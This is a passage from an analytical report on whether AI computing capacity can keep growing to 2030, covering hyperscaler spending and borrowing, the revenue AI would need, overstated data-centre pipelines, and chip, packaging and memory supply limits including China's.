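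This study assumes the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast, so it is evidence about the effects of a slowdown but not its likelihood. It also assumes that computing, not researchers' time, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems took over the research and could make progress without more computing, the delays would be shorter.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth might slow even before money runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but very large data centres usually take one to three years, and the article estimated four to five years for Meta's Hyperion. With longer projects, investors must commit to the next site before they know whether the last one paid off. The evidence since then is mixed, because the largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under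 two years.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that their capital spending had grown by about 70% a year since early 2023, and their operating cash flow by about 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that five big technology companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion from operations. This was the first time in figures going back to 2011 that their spending exceeded their operating cash flow. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. They have also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further cuts would free little money.

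Some of the companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow earlier than the trends implied. Epoch AI expected this to happen at Alphabet around the start of 2027 and at Meta around the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash flow in both the second and third quarters of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists Amazon and Meta as also having negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) in the third quarter. One-off costs, including a European Commission fine, contributed to Alphabet's deficit. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow.

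None of this has slowed spending yet. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, slightly less than they planned in July. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not to save money. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year.

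Even $1 trillion would be an increase of only about 37%, roughly half the recent rate. Analysts likewise expect growth to slow in 2027 and then stop. But their forecasts have been unreliable so far. According to The Next Web (2026), the average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Analysts may be reluctant to predict large increases several years ahead, so their forecasts of flat spending after 2027 are weak evidence that growth will stop.

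### Borrowing the difference

A company can spend more than it earns for as long as investors will cover the difference. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that all five hyperscalers remain profitable. They can be profitable while short of cash because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use.

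Borrowing has grown quickly. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) reports that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion in eight days from 29 October 2026. Moltzen also cites Federal Reserve figures showing that debt related to advanced computing rose from less than 6% of new bonds from financially strong, non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Total public debt of this kind had passed $1.1 trillion by October, and the companies have over $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt.

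Lenders now charge some borrowers much more than others. On bonds due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15% interest, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. Insurance against Oracle failing to repay its debt has also become much more expensive since 2024. This suggests that weaker borrowers would have to slow down first. Brill (2026), who manages investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of the whole build-out.

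The best evidence against this case is Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examines how Anthropic pays for its data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure while its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The study traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided, much of it before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly.

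About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and lenders charge 8.5% on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

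Five other projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt equals $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's general estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for construction.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. If lenders would provide this much to a company with less than $9 billion of revenue, they should now provide more to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of projects by 2028.

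This argument is convincing for the next year or two, but much less so for 2029 or 2030. Lenders took only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without a guarantee, and the guarantors' finances are also limited. Google, for example, already has negative free cash flow and $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

If their operating cash flow keeps growing at 23%, the hyperscalers would need about $0.5 trillion more than that cash flow in 2027, $1.5 trillion more in 2028 and $3.4 trillion more in 2029 to keep chip sales growing 2.5-fold. The 2029 amount alone is three times all the public debt now outstanding for advanced computing. On the analysts' path, cash flow would catch up with spending around 2029, and the companies could stop borrowing for new sites. Faster growth in cash flow would shrink the gap on the 2.5-fold path, so the argument depends on how much customers will pay for AI.

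### Whether customers will pay for it

Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI is growing faster than the capacity to serve it. In May 2026, it calculated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of world capacity, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Epoch AI modelled how long each step takes, given the chips' arithmetic and memory speeds, and adjusted this timing model to match measurements from real systems. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million if each request included 128,000 tokens to read. Capacity was growing by 3.4 times a year.

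The demand figures are rougher. Google's token count and an estimated count for all providers had each grown about tenfold in a year. The researchers also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If their requests were long, the chips could meet the low end of that range but not the high end. The price of renting a GPU had also risen by about 30% in 2026, as it would if customers were competing for too few chips.

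A tenfold rise in tokens need not bring in ten times as much money. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. Many customers pay a flat monthly price. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a subscriber who uses ten times as much AI costs the provider about ten times as much. The technology analyst Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage in early 2026 came almost entirely from software development. Evans also expects AI developers to end up selling a low-margin commodity. In that case, demand could keep growing quickly without bringing in enough money to pay for ever-larger data centres.

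The cost of owning data centres gives a rough idea of how much revenue each side's forecast needs. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler's data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, upkeep, replacement of the servers and a normal return for investors. This is about 22% of the $38 billion needed to build it. If data centres last five years on average, and all the hyperscalers' capital spending counts as spending on data centres, the revenue needed each year is:

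| Path | Spending over five years | Revenue needed per year | Growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026, actual | $1.7 trillion | $0.4 trillion | – |
| 2026–2030, analysts' forecast | $5.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1.3 times a year |
| 2026–2030, sales grow 2.5-fold | $18 trillion | $4 trillion | 1.8 times a year |

The results are sensitive to how long servers last. If they lasted three years, the annual cost per gigawatt would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, and the revenue needed would increase by half.

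Some AI businesses are growing fast enough for either path. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's grew fivefold in about five months. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only around $70 billion in the first half of 2026, so most of the $0.4 trillion must come from ordinary cloud services, advertising and other established businesses, which grow much more slowly. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) puts total revenue growth at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about 16% a year.

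AI would therefore have to bring in most of $4 trillion a year, or about 12% of today's US GDP, for capacity to keep growing at its recent rate until 2030. The slower path also depends on AI revenue. If revenue grew by less than 1.3 times a year, companies would struggle to justify even keeping spending level at $1.1–1.2 trillion, and purchases of new computing could grow by less than 1.37 times a year.

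## The case that announced plans overstate future capacity

Developers have announced far more data centres than they are likely to build. Utilities feel the effects first because they must decide how many power plants and transmission lines to pay for. Energy analysts have studied the problem most closely, and many of them think that announcements and requests for grid connections are a poor basis for projecting capacity, no matter how strong demand for AI is.

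Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, is one of the best-known advocates of this view. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, found that forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators covering about three quarters of US electricity generation were usually higher than actual generation between 2009 and 2023. Nvidia, which benefits if people worry less about AI's electricity use, paid for the report. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, summarises a follow-up report for regulators that warns developers may be inflating or duplicating their requests.

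Koomey accepts that data centres are growing. Their share of US electricity use rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. Koomey (2026) reports in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* that national electricity use, which had been flat since 2018, grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Those rates are close to the 2.4% a year that utilities forecast in 2023, so that forecast has held up well so far.

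Later forecasts are much higher. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up what utilities expect for the next five years. In 2022 they expected national peak demand to grow by 24 GW, and in 2025 by 166 GW. Data centres account for roughly 90 GW of the newer figure. Grid Strategies thinks that may be 25 GW too much, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*

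### Why the totals are too high

A developer planning one data centre may ask several utilities for power and then build wherever the terms are best. In Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, Koomey says developers may approach five or more. If each of five utilities records the same 1 GW project, their combined queues show 5 GW. Texas lawmakers and PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, have both found such duplicates, according to Fortune (2025). Developers rarely disclose their alternative sites, so utilities cannot easily remove the duplicates.

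Many other requests work like options. A developer secures land, applies for power and then looks for a tenant and financing. If it finds neither, it can drop the plan at little cost. Georgia Power's list of possible large customers had reached 68 GW by May 2026, about four times the highest demand the utility has ever served. Projects with no binding contract or financial commitment made up more than 60 GW of that. Large technology companies also hold land in several places and quietly drop the sites they do not need, according to SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

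The headline figure for a project usually refers to its final phase, which may be many years away. The developer of Data City in Texas announced a 5 GW campus, of which only 300 MW was due in 2026. Cloudburst, also in Texas, announced 1.2 GW with a first phase of 50 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted the full 1.2 GW as due in 2026, although the developer had not promised this.

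Some sources also confuse facility power with the power available for computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) republishes Epoch AI's data and lists Abilene at 824 MW now and 1,154 MW planned, describing both as the power use of the whole site. But 824 MW is Epoch AI's estimate of IT power, and 1,154 MW is 1.4 times that, the usual ratio of facility power to IT power there. The apparent 40% expansion almost certainly reflects only the difference between these two measures.

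Even facility power can overstate what a site uses, because operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues studied 54 data centres in Texas. Among those with several years of data, peak demand levelled off after about two years at 40–50% of the approved connection. But only six were large AI sites, and AI sites may fill their connections faster.

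### The internet forecasts of 1999

Analysts who distrust today's forecasts often point to an earlier scare. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They expected half of the grid to power the digital economy within a decade. Investment banks, politicians and newspapers repeated the figures for years.

A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that included Koomey checked Mills's calculation and found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. A later study from the laboratory estimated that all office computers and network equipment in the United States used about 2% of the country's electricity. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, but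 growth nearly stopped between 2010 and 2018 as operators made them more efficient. In 2020, two decades after the forecast, data centres still used about 2% of US electricity.

Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computing would take, which is a good reason to check how much computers use today before extending a trend. Their error is weaker evidence about computing capacity, because the number of computers and the amount of work they did grew enormously during those decades. Today's forecasts also start from better measurements, and data centres' share of electricity use has more than doubled since 2020.

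### How much gets built

Several organisations have estimated how much of the announced capacity is likely to be built. Techstrong IT and CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) report figures from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, among others. The data firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* surveys 59 American data centres that plan to build their own power plants.

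| Stated capacity | Amount | Share with firmer backing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power requested by US data centres, 2026 | 1,066 GW | 28% likely to receive a commitment of power | Techstrong IT |
| US projects disclosed by the end of 2025 | 241 GW | 33% under active development | CleanTechnica |
| Requests to AEP Ohio before new rules | 30 GW | 19% led to new contracts | RMI |
| On-site power plants, mid-2026 | 90 GW | 3% operating or under construction, 36% permitted | Thomas |
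| World capacity due in 2026 | 16 GW | About 31% under construction early in the year | Sightline Climate |
| Capacity due in 2027 | 21.5 GW | 29% under construction in spring 2026 | CleanTechnica |

None of these shares is a completion rate. A project that has not started may start later, and one with a contract may still fail. AEP Ohio's figure comes closest to a test of how serious developers were. In 2025, regulators let the utility charge nonrefundable study fees and exit fees, and developers who had requested 30 GW signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW.

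ERCOT, which runs the main grid in Texas, reviewed large customers that were due to connect between 2022 and 2024. They connected about 220 days late on average, and the data centres among them eventually used about half the power they had requested. ERCOT now allows for both the delays and the lower use, and its adjusted forecast for 2030 includes only 37% of the requested total.

Requests are growing much faster than construction. ERCOT's queue of large customers rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 474 GW in 2026, more than five times its grid's record demand. Nationally, operators added 13.1 GW of data-centre capacity between August 2024 and July 2025, while the capacity under construction or in planning grew by 113.1 GW, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Wood Mackenzie finds that the high-confidence share of the pipeline has been shrinking, so the total is becoming less informative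 as it grows.

Delays have been more common than cancellations. Sightline Climate found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late, and it predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not be ready by the end of that year. *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (Latitude Media, 2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by early 2026. Cancellations have since increased. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that developers stopped sixteen projects in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at $64 billion.

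That sum would pay for about 1.7 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, or about 5 GW if the money covers only land and buildings. Either amount is small compared with the 241 GW pipeline, so recorded cancellations explain little of the gap between plans and construction. Most of the missing capacity is probably in projects that developers neither started nor formally cancelled.

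Even a rich company with a site already under construction can change its schedule. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Work on an expansion was under way by May 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be finished two years later. In November 2026 the site had 369 MW of IT power, less than a fifth of the planned total in the same unit. The original schedule was too optimistic, but a forecast that dropped the second phase after the pause would have missed one of the largest expansions now under way.

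### Measuring growth without announcements

The main reply is that the best projections are based on chip sales, systems already running and sites where construction has started, not on announcements. Removing every speculative request from the grid queues would not change the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that the widely repeated claim that half of 2026 capacity will be late or cancelled rests on the wrong list of projects. In their view, Sightline Climate mostly tracks large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers who were never likely to finish in 2026. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, while Sightline Climate found 5 GW in total. They suggest that a project becomes more credible once it has at least two of three things: land, permits and a definite source of power. Over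 the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of year-end capacity in North America by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

Chip sales support SemiAnalysis's criticism of the list, although SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset and a stable forecast can still be wrong. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW of new data-centre capacity in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Companies sold about 13 million H100e that year, which would need over 10 GW of IT power even at Abilene's 810 watts each. Some of those chips had not been installed by the end of the year, and others went into smaller data centres or ones announced before 2024. Even so, the difference suggests that the list missed a good deal of construction.

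Chip sales and satellite images cannot establish how much capacity will exist several years from now, and even a site under construction may open late. Epoch AI expects Stargate New Mexico, the largest site on its list for 2028, to be complete in December 2028. SemiAnalysis does not expect the site to have power before 2029, because the state refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross public land and federal regulators then opened a longer review. If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest site projected for the end of 2028 would be Fairwater, with about 4.5 million H100e, instead of Stargate New Mexico, with 5.1 million.

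### Discounting a stated pipeline

A simple calculation shows how much the discounts matter. Suppose developers promised to open the 241 GW of US projects in equal steps from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, or 48.2 GW a year. The capacity that actually opens is then:

capacity opened = 48.2 GW × (years since the start of 2026 − delay in years) × build rate

ERCOT's average delay of 220 days is 0.6 years. The share of projects under active development, 33%, can serve as a rough build rate.

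| Assumption | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything opens on time | 145 GW | 241 GW |
| Everything opens 220 days late | 116 GW | 212 GW |
| 33% opens, 220 days late | 38 GW | 70 GW |
| 33% opens, 220 days late, and uses half its connection | 19 GW | 35 GW |

The delay alone lowers the total by 20% in 2028 but by only 12% in 2030, because a fixed delay matters less over a longer period. The 33% build rate lowers the total by two thirds in both years. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Texas after checking a sample of projects individually. Longer delays and some allowance for failures cut their forecast for 2027 from 35.8 to 19.4 GW, but the original and adjusted forecasts both reached about 44.8 GW by 2030. They judged that most of the projects in their commercial database would probably be finished, so a 33% build rate may be too low for projects that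 have already been vetted.

The last row of the table applies to electricity more clearly than to computing. If a data centre uses half the power its grid connection allows because half the building is empty, it has half the expected chips. If the building is full but the chips seldom all run at top speed, its peak computing capacity is unchanged.

Dividing the 2028 totals by 1.3 converts facility power to IT power, and dividing the result by 575 watts per H100e, midway between the figure for Abilene today and the estimate for New Mexico, gives the capacity in H100e. If all the projects were for AI, the full pipeline would hold about 190 million H100e, and the discounted pipeline, with a 33% build rate and a delay, would hold about 50 million. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy about 320 million H100e between 2026 and 2028. The United States would receive 230 million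 of them at its recent share of 72%. The full pipeline would have room for most of the US chips, and the discounted pipeline would have room for less than a quarter.

The figure of 50 million is probably too low. Nine American sites on Epoch AI's list would supply 29 million alone, and the pipeline leaves out every project announced since the end of 2025. Even at a build rate of 60%, though, the total would be only about 93 million. For sales to stay on trend through 2028, developers would have to finish most of what they had announced by the end of 2025, or find room for the chips in projects announced later.

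## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

New buildings add computing capacity only if factories can make enough chips to fill them. Factories can make enough for a single cluster, even a huge one. The machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 has 2 million chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, or roughly 2 million H100e, in its third financial quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, so 2 million is about four months of its output.

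Chips are also getting faster. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, runs at about 35 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. If its 8-bit speed is half that, one Rubin counts as about 9 H100e, and 2.3 million Rubins would match the 20 million H100s in the 2030 projection. In a shortage, a rich company could get that many by outbidding other buyers, but this would leave fewer chips for everyone else. A shortage would therefore limit the world total long before it limited the largest cluster.

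### How an AI chip is made

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, divides the process into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google and other companies design chips and pay manufacturers to fabricate and package them. One manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

In fabrication, TSMC prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Its most advanced processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm (nanometres), and a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a more powerful chip have to combine several.

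SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of very fine wires. It calls this packaging process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, each combine two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

In 2025 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging were much scarcer than processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm wafers. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but almost nobody else was using CoWoS or HBM.

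| Stage | Main suppliers | Recent output | Expansion plans | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | 13 plants in Taiwan and 5–6 abroad, some of them for packaging | 2–3 years for a new plant |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | About 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 130,000 at the end of 2026 | At least 200,000 a month in 2027, 260,000 by 2028 | At least 7–9 months for equipment |
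| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars of new plants by 2030 | Years for a new plant, less to convert an existing memory line |

Packaging has expanded fastest. TSMC could process about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, and its capacity has roughly doubled each year since. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports that TSMC had planned 110,000 a month for the end of 2026 but would pass 130,000. The 2027 target is about 200,000, though optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the 2028 plan at 260,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC still called its capacity "extremely tight" in July. Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely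 tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) reports that outside packaging companies are expanding too.

Chip packages are growing, so fewer fit on each wafer, and making more wafers does not always produce more chips. TSMC's largest package in 2026 has 5.5 times the area of the largest die it can print. The company plans packages with 9.5 times that die's area in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

Wafer production is slower to expand. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that a new plant takes two to three years to build, according to t.media. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's second Arizona plant should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3 nm plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC also expects to double its 2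 nm chip output in 2027.

TSMC has become less confident that it can expand as fast as it wants. In July its finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to its plans (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight and expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 2026). The company said it had checked its customers' finances, construction sites and power supplies, and still found more demand than it could meet. TSMC benefits when investors believe in the AI boom, but it would also lose money on idle factories if it overestimated demand.

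### What the trend requires by 2030

Companies bought about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will buy about 1.3 billion in 2030 alone. Because chips improve, production can grow more slowly than computing capacity:

growth in number of chips = 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.56 times a year

growth in silicon area = 2.5 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.85 times a year

Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015. AI 2027's forecast used a factor of 1.35 a year for performance per unit of silicon area. The first figure is higher because chips have also become bigger. For factories, silicon area matters more than the number of chips.

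The table starts from an average of 3 H100e per chip in 2026. Nvidia's chips average about 3.9 and Google's recent TPUs 2.5, while many others are slower. The wafer column starts from 2025, when AI chips used about 400,000 advanced wafers, or 12% of the total.

| Year | Computing sold (H100e) | AI chips | Advanced wafers needed | CoWoS wafers needed per month | TSMC's CoWoS plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
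| 2026 | 33 million | 11 million | 0.7 million | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 2027 | 81 million | 17 million | 1.4 million | 240,000 | 200,000–260,000 |
| 2028 | 200 million | 27 million | 2.6 million | 450,000 | 260,000 |
| 2029 | 510 million | 42 million | 4.7 million | 830,000 | – |
| 2030 | 1.3 billion | 65 million | 8.7 million | 1.5 million | – |

The trend would require 65 million chips in 2030, which is within the range of 7.4 to 144 million that Pilz and colleagues thought factories could make. This number depends heavily on how fast chips improve. At the slower rate that Pilz and colleagues estimated for AI chips in general, a factor of 1.38 a year, the trend would require nearly 120 million.

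The packaging plans roughly match the trend in 2027 but fall well short in 2028. That gap may shrink, because TSMC has already beaten one target and could order more equipment in 2027 for use in 2028. Rubin should also help, since it improves on Blackwell by much more than 1.35-fold a year. If Nvidia's average chip goes from 3.9 to 9 H100e in two years without a larger package, doubling packaging capacity would raise computing output 4.6-fold, which is still less than the 6.25-fold increase the trend requires.

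Wafers are a more serious problem towards 2030. In 2028 AI chips would need about three quarters as many advanced wafers as the whole world made in 2025, and in 2030 about 2.6 times as many. Even if AI chips used every advanced wafer, production would have to grow by 21% a year from 2025 to 2030. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, though it is now concentrating its expansion on advanced chips. AI chips will also have to share advanced wafers with ordinary processors, and AI agents increase demand for those processors too.

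TSMC does not say how many wafers its new plants will produce, but its revenue forecast gives some idea. MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that in January the company expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. If revenue per unit of silicon stayed constant, computing output would grow about 2.1-fold a year (1.57 × 1.35). Growth would be slower if TSMC raised its prices, but the revenue forecast may already be too low. Since January, TSMC has raised its 2026 forecasts of total revenue growth from about 30% to 44% and of investment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

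Forecasts of HBM supply suggest a similar rate. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Nvidia's output would grow about 2.1 times a year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. It assumed that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM would fall from 52% to 44%, leaving more for its rivals. If rivals got as much computing from each gigabyte as Nvidia, the world total in 2028 would be about 230 million H100e. In 2026 they seem to be getting only about half as much, and at that ratio the total would be 160 million. Continuing the trend would require 200 million, which is possible on these forecasts but far from certain.

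If sales grew 2.1-fold a year after 2026 instead of following the 2.5-fold trend, companies would have bought about 1.2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, rather than 2.1 billion. If spending levelled off after 2027, as financial analysts expect, they would have bought 480 million. Manufacturing limits could therefore slow growth somewhat, but probably less than a halt in spending growth would.

### The memory shortage of 2026

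HBM uses the same kind of memory die, called DRAM, as phones, computers and cars. When memory makers produce more HBM, they have less capacity for everyone else unless they build new plants. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips drove up the prices of smartphones, cars and games consoles in 2025, because their makers buy memory from the same companies as AI chip makers. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting price-sensitive consumer markets. Its revenue from smartphone chips fell by 4% in the second quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose by 20%.

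So far, buyers of consumer electronics seem to have borne most of the cost, because AI companies can pay more for memory than makers of cheap phones can. Sales of AI computing capacity have stayed on their 2.5-fold trend, and TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter during the shortage. AI companies would probably have bought more chips if they could, since Epoch AI thinks HBM may have been the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

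AI companies can get more memory by outbidding other buyers, but only until those buyers have little left to give up. After that, growth would have to come from new plants or from using less memory in each chip.

Nvidia is already considering using less memory per chip. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, about 1,000 gigabytes. Newer reports describe versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI uses 256 as its central estimate. Because H100e measures only arithmetic performance, it could keep growing at the same rate even if a memory shortage made the new chips less useful for running large models and long conversations than Nvidia had planned.

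### Rubin and the gap between generations

Because Nvidia's accounts up to July included no Rubin sales, estimates for 2026 depend on how many Rubins it ships later in the year. Epoch AI estimates 23 million H100e from 5.9 million chips, an average of 3.9 each. If all the chips were B200s or B300s, at 2.5 H100e each, the total would be about 15 million. More than a third of the estimate therefore depends on Rubin arriving on time.

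If Rubin had slipped to 2027 and nothing else had changed, world sales in 2026 would be about 25 million H100e instead of 33 million. Sales would grow by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5, even though factories made the same number of chips. Growth in 2027 would then look unusually fast.

The same thing happens from quarter to quarter. If Nvidia sells 1.5 million chips in a quarter, they add about 3.7 million H100e when all are B300s and about 7 million when a third are Rubins. A lull between chip generations may explain the weaker growth in some of Epoch AI's recent data. Growth rates measured over a full chip generation, about two years, are more reliable than those measured over two or three quarters.

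Other companies' chips smooth out the total a little, because they come out at different times. Google's move to faster TPUs partly offset Nvidia's lull in the third quarter. Broadcom also began production shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, which its chief executive compares to Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was 221% higher than a year earlier, and the company expects that business may double in 2027, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports.

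Nvidia's next steps are less certain. Recent reports say that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028, when Nvidia is also due to introduce the following generation, Feynman. A delay to either would slow the growth of computing capacity even if TSMC and the memory makers met all their targets.

### China as a test of constrained supply

Chinese companies have money, construction crews and electricity, but US export controls stop them from buying the best AI chips and much of the equipment and memory needed to make their own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. These are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

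Memory limits Huawei more than processor dies do. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory shows how short it is:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
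| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before export controls | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figure is highly speculative. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is forecast to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could still make only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei's chips would be slower than Nvidia's even with plenty of memory, because SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's.

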